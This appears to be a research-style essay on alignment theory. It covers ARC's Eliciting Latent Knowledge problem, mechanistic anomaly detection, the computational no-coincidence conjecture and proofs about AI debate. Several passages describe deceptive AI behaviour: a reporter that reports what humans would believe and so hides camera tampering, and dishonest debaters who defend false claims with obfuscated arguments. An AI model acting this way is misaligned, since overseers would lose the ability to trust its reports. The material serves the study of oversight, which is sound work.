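In round one, the builder proposes to train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can see what happened, because people can't label the hard cases reliably. The reporter might then answer hard questions honestly too. For the test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. It can be used to infer the probable values of unseen variables from observed ones.

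The builder hopes for what Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into human ones. The predictor might record what is at every point (x, y, z) in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The direct translator would find the point where the diamond is and check which human description covers it. The breaker describes another reporter, the human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. It is unrelated to the simulators in cryptographic proofs. The two reporters would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" as follows.

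| Situation | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera perfectly | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters fit the training data perfectly, so the data give no reason to expect one over the other. If people mislabel some of the data, the human simulator fits better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

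In the second round, the builder tries to repair the strategy with labels from someone who knows more than the observers do. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that they were exploited, and concludes that the camera is working. The direct translator gets this training example right, while a reporter that imitates the observer gets it wrong.

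The breaker responds with a more thorough human simulator, which checks for all hundred vulnerabilities before it answers. Drawing every possible inference would take too much computation, but the simulator can draw enough to miss only the tampering that the predictor also misses. It therefore fits the new data as well as the direct translator does. But it still reasons only with human concepts. If the vault's AI later finds an attack that exploits a property of transistors unknown to physicists, the simulator will answer that the diamond is safe.

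In **round three**, the builder tries to extend the human concepts. AI assistants help people run experiments, form hypotheses and learn new science, so that the operator can devise and label attacks that nobody could have understood before. There are several proposals for training such assistants, including AI debate, and all of them may fail, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and do their best.

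In the breaker's counterexample, the predictor acquired its knowledge by gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. Science, even automated science, might need far more computation to reach the same knowledge. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could take much less computation to train than a system that also explains why each protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training an unaligned system, because they expect strong incentives to build the unaligned one. A bad reporter could use the best human-understandable model that this amount of computation allows, match every label, and still miss an attack that depends on something outside that model.

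The next repair is to let an optimiser search for the change to people's concepts that would most improve their predictions. But the best predictive model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief", in which case people would predict very well but have no way to label what happened. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the problem of matching such a model's concepts to human ones, and they spend most of the rest of the report on it.

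### Penalties for the wrong reporter

Since better data did not separate the two reporters, the builder next looks at how they work inside. The human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only needs to locate each human concept among the predictor's variables. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour the translator. But the size of the human model is fixed, while the translation gets longer as the predictor's concepts differ more from ours. If the human model takes ten million bits to describe, the penalty favours the translator when the translation takes one million bits, but favours the simulator when it takes a hundred million.

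A penalty on computing time has a similar problem with very large predictors, though the breaker's case is weaker. The direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, whereas the human simulator has to make its own. The breaker can only argue that the inferences needed in training might be easy. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a data set hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage, and they left the idea open for further research.

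The builder also penalises reporters that depend on the predictor's late calculations. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor calculates last, while the direct translator can stop as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. In the breaker's counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera so skilfully that nobody will ever notice, and will take the diamond only if the theft is certain to go undetected. After the tampering, the predictor may not yet have worked out whether the theft will happen, but it is already settled that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is settled will often finish sooner than an honest one, so the penalty can favour it.

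### What counts as a win

To win a round, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. In one case, a thief swaps the diamond for a fake. A model that can predict how people use the words "diamond" and "still in the room" presumably understands the question. The diamond is gone, so "yes" is plainly wrong. And the model predicted the video correctly only because it took the fake into account. Christiano and colleagues exclude borderline cases, where people might disagree about what counts as tampering, and call the remaining problem the narrow version of ELK.

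The encryption game has a much simpler winning condition, b′ = b. A computer could run that game a million times and count the adversary's wins. Nobody can check this way whether a model knows its answer is wrong, so the builder and breaker have to agree on whether it does. An encryption scheme can still be secure if it fails with negligible probability, but in ELK a single possible world where a strategy fails is enough to defeat it. Christiano and colleagues say a strategy must not fail in the Bayes net case, however unlikely it is that a real predictor works that way.

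The builder's victory is also weaker than a security proof. A reduction covers every efficient adversary, including ones that nobody has imagined, provided the underlying problem is hard. The ELK game ends when people have tried hard to think of a counterexample and can't. Christiano expects this work to yield convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure, but not a proof of safety. Rogaway described trust in ciphers before 1982 in much the same terms.

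### Stories before definitions

Christiano defended this informality in 2021 by pointing to the early days of modern cryptography. He says cryptographers then worked by telling stories about how someone might learn something about your secret, and only gradually turned those stories into definitions like semantic security. People who worked on interactive and zero-knowledge proofs also reasoned with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them. He adds that cryptographers still sometimes go back to stories when they need a new definition.

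Christiano sees an important difference, which he expected to make traditional theorists harder to recruit. Theorists who say that an algorithm runs slowly on some graph can list its every vertex and edge, but a story about the world can never be made fully precise, because too much is going on in it. He concedes that theorists therefore have better grounds for deciding what counts as a hard case. But he thinks the difference is usually one of degree, since theorists rarely write out the whole graph either. He cares about being able to add detail wherever the argument requires it.

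Adding detail can show that a story is impossible. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI predicts video by simulating the world atom by atom, and has no concepts that people would recognise. He noticed that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which can't be done in full detail. He then changed the story so that the AI reasons loosely about some parts of the world and uses unfamiliar low-level concepts for others. The new story still had the original problem, but finding the impossibility forced him to say which parts of the story mattered.

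The comparison fits the objections about suits of cards and faces behind handkerchiefs that Goldwasser and Micali raised before they had their definition. They had an easier starting point, though, because messages, ciphertexts and efficient algorithms were already mathematical objects, and they had to find the right relation between them. For ELK, researchers would also have to define what a model knows, and it is much less clear what kind of mathematical object that is.

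### Reasons for assuming the worst

Christiano and colleagues fear that a method which works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. Any method that relies on people outsmarting the AI would have this weakness. They also hope that the worst case is easier to work on, because researchers can think through a simplified example in an afternoon, without waiting for experiments or dealing with the complications of a real network. A comment on a related post by Buck Shlegeris also describes the worst case as often far easier to think about than a realistic one. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent, and thought that a failed search would probably identify a simple situation in which misalignment seems inevitable.

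*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) separates reasons for assuming the worst case that people tend to confuse. One is that something may be searching for your mistakes. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposals, the AI will probably find a harmful one that they miss, however rare such proposals are. Gradient descent doesn't search for harmful models. It may still produce one if most of the models it could find are harmful, but if half were aligned, the developers would have a 50 per cent chance of getting an aligned one. The risk from gradient descent therefore depends on how common harmful models are, not just on whether one exists.

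Cryptographers also assume the worst case because they want methods that work in every easier situation. When they invented public-key encryption, they assumed an eavesdropper who reads every message, though they did not think this was usually true. If they had found no method that worked, they would have learned that people must keep eavesdroppers out by other means. Shlegeris adds that someone may work on unlikely disasters because their effort makes the most difference there, or because a hundred unlikely failures can add up to a likely one.

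The SmartVault involves both kinds of selection that Shlegeris separates. The search procedure looks for actions that score well, so if a human simulator does the scoring, the search will favour tampering that people can't detect. Gradient descent selects the reporter, but it doesn't select for dishonesty. The breaker in round one therefore shows only that training might produce the human simulator. This counts as a defeat for the builder only on the cryptographers' reasoning that a strategy should work whatever the facts about neural networks turn out to be.

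A worst-case standard may be impossible to meet. Dwork and Naor let their adversary have any auxiliary information, and under that assumption no useful database could meet Dalenius's goal. The worst case of ELK may not have a solution either. The Alignment Research Center also acknowledges that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models.

### Whether the game discards good ideas

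The same drawback is central to an objection to the game itself. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski recommends the game as a general way to clarify plans and concepts. He points out that the human simulator is one of a large class of counterexamples. Whatever feedback people give in training, the data will fit both what they meant to teach and an accurate model of how they give feedback.

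The commenter TurnTrout replied that players of this game keep assuming that one speculative danger after another is real, until they are searching a tiny, contorted part of the solution space. TurnTrout's example is a network that has learned from ordinary data and is then rewarded for approaching diamonds. The early rewards might strengthen the network's existing concept of a diamond, so that it never develops a motive to manipulate the training process. Whether this happens depends on details of the network and its training. TurnTrout often saw people conclude from a counterexample that simple reinforcement learning (training by reward) won't work, when they could have asked which settings make it work and run experiments to find out.

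Demski answered that the builder can make this argument. He thinks of the game as a search in which counterexamples lower the estimated value of an approach, and players can return to it if others look worse. If the breaker finds a testable assumption, the builder may test it next. The breaker's counterexamples should also be plausible. Suppose a plan works only if at least one of several coins lands heads. With ten coins, it fails about once in a thousand tries, which may be too often if failure is catastrophic, but with a billion coins the chance of failure is small enough to ignore.

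TurnTrout accepted that a game played like this would be productive, and said the criticism was of the game as TurnTrout remembered people playing it. TurnTrout and Demski still disagreed about experiments. Demski doubts that we can learn much about far more capable systems by observing present ones. He also thinks that a large enough network may contain the beginnings of the unwanted motive from the start, so that training would have to select against it. TurnTrout expects early training to favour simpler motives. Demski said that a measure of simplicity which reliably excluded models of the training process would basically solve the problem, but that as far as he knew nobody had made that argument work.

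Demski's reply is convincing for his version of the game, in which probability counts. It is much less convincing for the version in the ELK report, where a strategy that would work on nearly every real network still loses to one unlikely Bayes net. Cryptographers have done well with this strictness, so the objection does not show that it is a mistake, but it is a good reason for other researchers to keep testing strategies the game rejects. Christiano has moved some way in this direction. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that he used to underrate scientific understanding of AI systems and now thinks it should be the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort left for fundamentally new methods.

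### After the report

Christiano and colleagues hoped to be much closer by the end of 2022 to either solving ELK or understanding clearly what makes it difficult. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in November 2022, Christiano wrote that ARC had moved almost entirely to one approach, which the original report had named as its top candidate. The approach is to find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's internal workings, of why it predicts a diamond on camera in ordinary cases, and then to check whether the same explanation applies when it predicts a diamond in a new case. It would not apply if a thief had swapped in a fake, because the camera would then show a diamond for a different reason.

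In the simplest version, the picture has several separate possible causes. Suppose that in the training data nobody tried to steal the diamond in 95 per cent of cases, the vault stopped a thief in 4.99 per cent, and unnoticed tampering caused the picture in the remaining 0.01 per cent. The owners don't know which causes are bad, but they are confident that bad ones make up at most 0.1 per cent of cases. Any set of causes that covers at least 99.9 per cent might therefore be all the good ones, and a new case raises an alarm if it depends on a cause that one of these sets leaves out. Tampering is rare enough to be left out, but the vault's defences are not, so a thwarted theft raises no alarm. If the training data contained no attempted thefts, however, a clever new defence would look as suspicious as tampering, and Christiano had only tentative ideas for dealing with this.

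ARC also had no adequate definition of an explanation. It was working on one, and on how to find explanations in a trained network and use them to detect anomalies. Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. By the end of 2022, ARC had neither a solution nor an argument that none exists. It had made some progress by replacing a question about honest answers with one about explanations, which looked easier to state mathematically and which ARC later pursued through formal conjectures. This was still well short of what ARC had hoped for in the report.

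Early tests of the new approach had mixed results. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, the interpretability team at EleutherAI, an AI research group, detected anomalies very well on many tasks but not all. Its new methods, which trace how parts of a network contribute to its output, did not consistently beat simpler ones that use only the network's internal activity. The team tested existing language models, so the results provide little evidence about whether the idea could work in the worst case.

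Mechanistic anomaly detection has since become an optional part of ARC's plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by one of its researchers, says that it has mostly been set aside for now and that nobody has stated the hope behind it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, still believes that explanations could help people train models on the causes of what they observe, but writes that ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably harder. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

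## The no-coincidence conjecture as a precise version of an informal worry

ARC's later approach to ELK depends on finding out why a network behaves as it does. But a network might have a striking property for no reason that anyone could state. For instance, it might never produce a certain disastrous output just because its billions of weights happen to combine that way. Someone examining the network would find no explanation for this and could confirm it only by trying every input.

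Researchers disagree about whether this can happen, and the question is hard to settle in words. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, written by Eric Neyman for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2025, turns the disagreement into a mathematical conjecture. According to its opening note, the conjecture dates to 2023, and ARC's confidence in its whole agenda rests partly on it.

Neyman starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, though nobody has proved it. If the digit 3 made up 11 per cent, there ought to be a reason, and there is no sign of one. Mathematicians can understand a reason without having a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than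 those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The conjecture for circuits

A circuit is a network of logic gates that turns one string of bits into another. ARC uses reversible circuits, in which each gate and the circuit as a whole send different inputs to different outputs. The circuit C has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

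There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and a random function would give each of them an output ending in n zeros with probability 1/2^n. With n = 10, that is about a million inputs with a chance of about one in a thousand each, so we expect about a thousand hits. The probability of no hits at all is roughly

(1 − 1/2^n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

which for n = 10 is less than 1 in 10^440. Some circuits have P anyway, for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, turns the n final zeros into n final ones.

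The conjecture is that there is an efficient verifier V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

1. for every circuit C that has P, there is an advice string of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept;
2. for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

V comes first in this statement, so a single verifier has to work for all circuits, while the advice can differ for each one. The advice has to be short because otherwise it could list the output for every relevant input. The statement requires only that the advice exists, not that anyone can find it.

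The two conditions are a form of completeness and soundness, but completeness is the strict one here, the reverse of what Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan wanted. V may wrongly accept a circuit with structure that could produce P. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern should produce one hit on average, so it has P with probability 1/e, or about 37 per cent. V has to accept these circuits when they have P. If the untouched bits are the only structure V can use, it will also accept the 63 per cent that lack P.

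If V could make no such mistakes, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists, and ARC, believe to be false. NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a short, easily checked proof, and coNP those for which a "no" has one. A single input that gives a hit proves that a circuit lacks P, but it is much harder to prove that no such input exists. Any puzzle can be built into a circuit that reads a proposed solution x and n further bits z, leaves z unchanged if x is correct, and flips every bit of z if x is wrong. The circuit has P exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so short proofs of P would give short proofs that puzzles are unsolvable. Under the 99 per cent requirement, V only has to detect that a circuit differs from a random one in a way that might lead to P.

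Random circuits are therefore the standard for having no structure, just as random strings are the standard for having no pattern in cryptography. A string is pseudorandom if no efficient test can tell it from a truly random one. V is a similar test for circuits, except that it gets a hint. Cryptographers want all such tests to fail, whereas ARC hopes that one succeeds.

This comparison makes sense only if random circuits behave like random functions, since otherwise P might be common. ARC's first version used ordinary circuits with one output bit, and the coincidence was that the output is always 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so this was unsurprising. V could also have checked for it by trying a few random inputs. In the second version, the circuit had 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that it never outputs all zeros.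 Trying random inputs no longer worked, because exceptions can be too rare to find, but random circuits were still too often constant. Reversible circuits avoid this problem, and computer scientists conjecture that deep enough random ones are pseudorandom. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, says that if P turned out not to be rare among them, ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

The conjecture also depends on which gates the circuits use. A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* pointed out that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates, a standard reversible gate, always maps all zeros to all zeros. No such circuit has P, so a verifier that rejects everything would meet both conditions. ARC's suggested distribution instead draws from all 40,320 reversible gates on three bits.

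### Random neural networks

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a version for neural networks and credits the question to Christiano. The network takes in 2n bits and outputs n numbers, and an all-negative output represents disaster. The task is to distinguish a network with random weights from a safe one, whose output has at least one positive number for every input. A single input that produces an all-negative output proves that a network is not safe. Christiano conjectures that a short witness can also show, with, say, 99 per cent confidence, that a network is safe and not random.

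This question has the same problem as ARC's first version if random networks compute nearly constant functions. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) works out when they do. This depends on the activation function σ, which each neuron applies to a weighted sum of its inputs. ReLU, a common choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its outputs are never negative, so their average is positive whatever the network's input is. The next layer receives this positive average for every input, which makes its outputs for different inputs more alike.

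A deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output for every input. That output has n entries, and the chance that all are negative is 1/2^n, so nearly every random network is "safe" in the sense of the conjecture. This leaves no coincidence to explain, and Aaronson notes that the two cases are usually impossible to tell apart.

Dunbar and Aaronson follow the correlation k between a neuron's weighted sums for two different inputs. They scale the weights so that the variance stays the same from layer to layer, and set the constant terms to zero. In a very wide network, one layer then changes k to

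E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²]

where z, z₁ and z₂ are standard normal variables and z₁ and z₂ have correlation k. If k is 0, then z₁ and z₂ are independent and the numerator is the square of E[σ(z)]. Uncorrelated inputs thus stay uncorrelated only if E[σ(z)] = 0. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, for any nonlinear σ, repeating this step brings every k between −1 and 1 to the same final value. That value is zero exactly when σ has mean zero.

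ReLU has mean 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and mean square 1/2, so one layer raises a correlation of 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU gives a shifted version with mean zero. For two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| Layers passed | ReLU | Shifted ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

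The function tanh, another common choice, has mean zero and needs no shift.

The theorem relies on an approximation for wide networks, and the width generally has to grow exponentially with the depth. Even then, it shows only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. The theorem also covers a fixed set of inputs, while the conjecture concerns exponentially many, so it does not on its own show that safe networks are as rare as e^(−2^n).

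Dunbar and Aaronson end with a formal conjecture for tanh networks, and are agnostic about whether it is true. As printed, it gives the network n input bits and n outputs, which seems to be a slip. There are then 2^n inputs, each with a 1/2^n chance of an all-negative output, so we expect one such output per network. If the outputs behave independently, about 37 per cent of random networks have none. V would have to accept all of these, but the conjecture lets it accept at most 1 per cent of random networks. Aaronson's talk uses 2n input bits, which avoids this problem because the expected number of all-negative outputs is then 2^n.

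### Reasons for belief and doubt

ARC believes the conjecture because of an intuition similar to Gowers's principle. The chance that a random function has P, e^(−2^n), is so small that we should not expect even one circuit to have P by luck. For n = 30, this chance is about 1 in 2^1,500,000,000, while there are fewer than 2^1,000,000 circuits of the size ARC suggests, because each takes less than a million bits to describe.

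One objection in the comments is that most mathematical truths are arbitrary. The commenter's example is a simple program that runs for 15,000 steps without stopping, for no deeper reason. Hilton replies that he agrees many facts have no deeper reason. For example, if it takes 10 bits to specify a case, there are about a thousand cases, and something with a 1 per cent chance will happen in about ten of them. He claims only that there is a reason when coincidences are much more frequent than this sort of count predicts.

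There is also a little experimental evidence. Neyman reports that when ARC looked at small reversible circuits with property P, the structure responsible was obvious at a glance. He acknowledges that this may not hold for large circuits.

Aaronson is sceptical. He suspects that a network with the property may, by default, have it "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". The counting argument does not rule this out, because it shows only that a circuit with P is special, not that a short hint can reveal what makes it special.

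Deliberately scrambling a circuit is probably not enough to produce a counterexample. Suppose someone takes the circuit that flips every bit and efficiently rewrites it until it looks random. The advice could contain the original circuit and every random choice made in the rewriting, and V could repeat the process and check that it gets the same circuit. A counterexample would need circuits whose reason for having the property stays hidden even with the best possible short advice. According to a reply from ARC in the comments, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, so they presumably expect such circuits to exist.

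As of October 2026, there seems to be no published proof or refutation of the conjecture. ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. Refuting it unconditionally would also be hard. If NP = coNP, there is a verifier that makes no mistakes, and the conjecture holds as long as property P is rare, so a refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. A refutation that relies on some cryptographic assumption looks more realistic.

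Later work has addressed only peripheral parts of the question. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under a further assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) cites Dunbar and Aaronson but is about estimating a random network's average output.

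### From the conjecture back to alignment

The formal version gives people who disagreed about an intuition a definite claim to argue over, and it lets others find mistakes, as with the constant circuits and the Toffoli gates. But even a proof of the conjecture would leave much of the original worry unresolved.

One gap is that the advice may exist but be impossible to find in any reasonable time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) saw the same difficulty in one of its later principles. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC asks what use it is to know that an explanation exists if we can't find it, and proposes a variant in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains.

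The soundness condition is also too weak to certify a particular network. It limits mistakes on random networks, but neither trained networks nor networks designed to deceive are random. V could accept a network with a plausible structure and one disastrous input. For a safety guarantee, we would want the strict soundness that Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan ask for.

It is also unclear how much we would learn about real AI systems from a refutation. Dunbar and Aaronson write that a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. This seems too strong, because the first condition covers every circuit with P. The conjecture would fail if each candidate verifier missed a few contrived circuits, even if training never produced anything like them. ARC says a refutation might make it lose faith that networks are explainable and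 change direction, though it would first want to know whether the conjecture had failed for an unrelated reason.

The conjecture also concerns properties that hold for every input, whereas ARC most wants to explain why a trained network makes such good predictions on average. One commenter proposed a conjecture about that, and another argued that ARC should show that its abstract conjecture implies the concrete result it wants, which ARC has not done. In 2025 ARC turned to a goal closer to applications, that of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same time. The method must be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not formally defined.

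## Choosing the adversary in AI debate

AI debate is one proposal for training the honest assistants that Christiano and colleagues assumed in the ELK report. In a debate, two models argue about a question, and a judge who could not have answered it alone decides who won. Nobody has to explain what goes on inside either model. Since 2018 researchers have proved guarantees for several versions of debate. They differ mainly in what they assume the adversary, a dishonest debater, can compute, which arguments the rules let it make, and what an honest debater must compute to beat it.

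### Debate with unlimited computing power

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models to win a zero-sum game. Two debaters answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passports, but now has to settle only that last point. The approach depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

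"AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm to see how much a judge could learn from the game. If a single model presents its answers, this judge can handle problems in NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a short proof. If two models debate for polynomially many moves and play optimally, the same judge can handle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

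For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The count of four is right, so Bob picks the upper half. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks 12 to 15. After two more rounds, Alice has to defend a claim about a single number, such as that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. Each round halves the range, so a range of 2ⁿ numbers takes only n rounds.

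The guarantee is a form of completeness and soundness. Suppose Alice argues that the answer to a question is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. Completeness means that if the answer is yes, Alice has a strategy that beats every strategy Bob could use. Soundness means that if the answer is no, Bob has a strategy that beats every strategy Alice could use. Both conditions assume a judge who follows the rules and judges the final point correctly. They assume nothing about the dishonest debater, who has unlimited computing power, but they require its opponent to be honest, so there is no guarantee if both debaters lie.

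The honest debater also has unlimited computing power, and needs it. Bob can pick the half with the wrong count only if he knows the right counts, and the best known method of counting primes takes time exponential in n. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and did not expect practical learning algorithms to solve all of PSPACE. They ran one small experiment, in which two debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier acting as judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent, but the debaters could not lie about the pixels they chose.

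### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. They had stopped several dishonest tricks by changing the rules. For example, if a debater used an ambiguous word, a teammate who had not seen the later arguments might have to explain what it meant. But they had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

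Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how Alice can defend a false claim F. She picks a claim A that neither debater can assess, and argues for F in two steps, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one step is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. Bob knows this but can't tell which to attack. With a slightly more elaborate construction, Alice can keep splitting the steps in this way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 of them, only one of which is false.

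If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 500 different steps for an even chance. A judge who checks a few steps and accepts the argument if they are correct gives up soundness, because nearly every obfuscated argument will pass. Rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw would sacrifice completeness, since a dishonest Bob could get an honest argument rejected by claiming that one of its 1,000 correct steps must be wrong but that he can't find it.

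Another example uses a 2,048-bit number with secret prime factors. Alice claims that it has no such factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob can run an efficient test that proves her wrong, but he can't say which half of her argument is false without learning something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this argument because it looks so different from an honest proof. The obfuscated arguments in their physics debates were much harder to tell from honest ones.

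They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that this debater could verify with its own resources. For debaters limited to polynomial time, this means the class MA (roughly NP with a checker that may toss coins) instead of PSPACE. The 2018 theorem is still correct, but nobody could build its honest debater. Cryptographers usually avoid this problem by requiring a scheme's legitimate users to run in polynomial time.

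### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limited the honest debater and left the dishonest one unlimited. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but that nobody can look inside. Their definition sets a time limit for honest debaters, a time limit for the judge, and a maximum number of questions that the judge may put to the oracle. It then requires, for some constants c > 1/2 > s:

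1. if the answer is yes and Alice is honest, the judge accepts with probability at least c, whatever Bob does and however long he computes;
2. if the answer is no and Bob is honest, the judge accepts with probability at most s, whatever Alice does and however long she computes.

A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge needs far less, ideally asking the oracle a constant number of questions.

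In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the argument has 1,000 steps, Bob reads them all, but the judge only has to read one. Obfuscation fails because each step must be small enough for a person to judge, so an honest Bob can find the flaw by going through the steps in order. Alice can't offer "there is no prime factor below X" as a single step, and proving it would take far too many divisions to write out.

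Human judges also disagree with one another, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extend the result to an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities. In their example, a model reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and estimates that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob disputes the estimate, the judge asks some raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close to three quarters. Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long review, so the proof requires the procedure to be K-Lipschitz, which means that shifting every oracle probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. The number of questions the judge must ask is proportional to K². It stays constant if K does, but K can be as large as T for a procedure of T steps, and then the protocol doesn't reduce the judge's work.

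Honest debaters have to predict human judgement accurately, and the argument has to be short enough to write down. The second requirement removes much of the benefit Irving and colleagues wanted from debate, which was the ability to check huge arguments by following one path through them. For example, a model that had written a large program would have to document every line thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism.

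### Arguments that survive small errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets the debaters examine part of an argument again without writing out the rest. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to find a false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that subclaim, for d rounds, until a person can judge what remains. Alice gains if the next estimate, or the final human judgement, moves in the direction she predicted, and loses if it moves the other way, in proportion to the size of the move.

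Suppose Alice offers an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. If Bob knows that there is one flaw but not where it is, he can consistently say that the conclusion is certainly false and that each step is 99.9 per cent likely to be true. If Alice picks a step at random and says that his probability is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case, so on average she gains nothing. She also misses a reward the protocol gives for answers that agree with Bob's opening estimate.

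A dishonest Bob can say the same about 1,000 steps that are all true. An honest Alice then finds him wrong by only 0.001 on each step, which earns her almost nothing, although he is completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let z′ be random answers, each of which differs from the correct one with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such z′,

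Pr[z′ leads to a different conclusion from z] ≤ ρ × ε

An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps has ρ = 1,000, because an error probability of 0.001 per step is enough to make the conclusion always wrong. A majority vote can be much more stable. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 support it, a single error overturns the majority, so ρ is 50.

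The completeness theorem covers an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument. On nearly all questions her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. Soundness applies to every Alice in a chosen class, such as all networks of a certain size, and doesn't require stability. For each of them there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

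Pr[Alice answers correctly] / ρ^(d+1) + η

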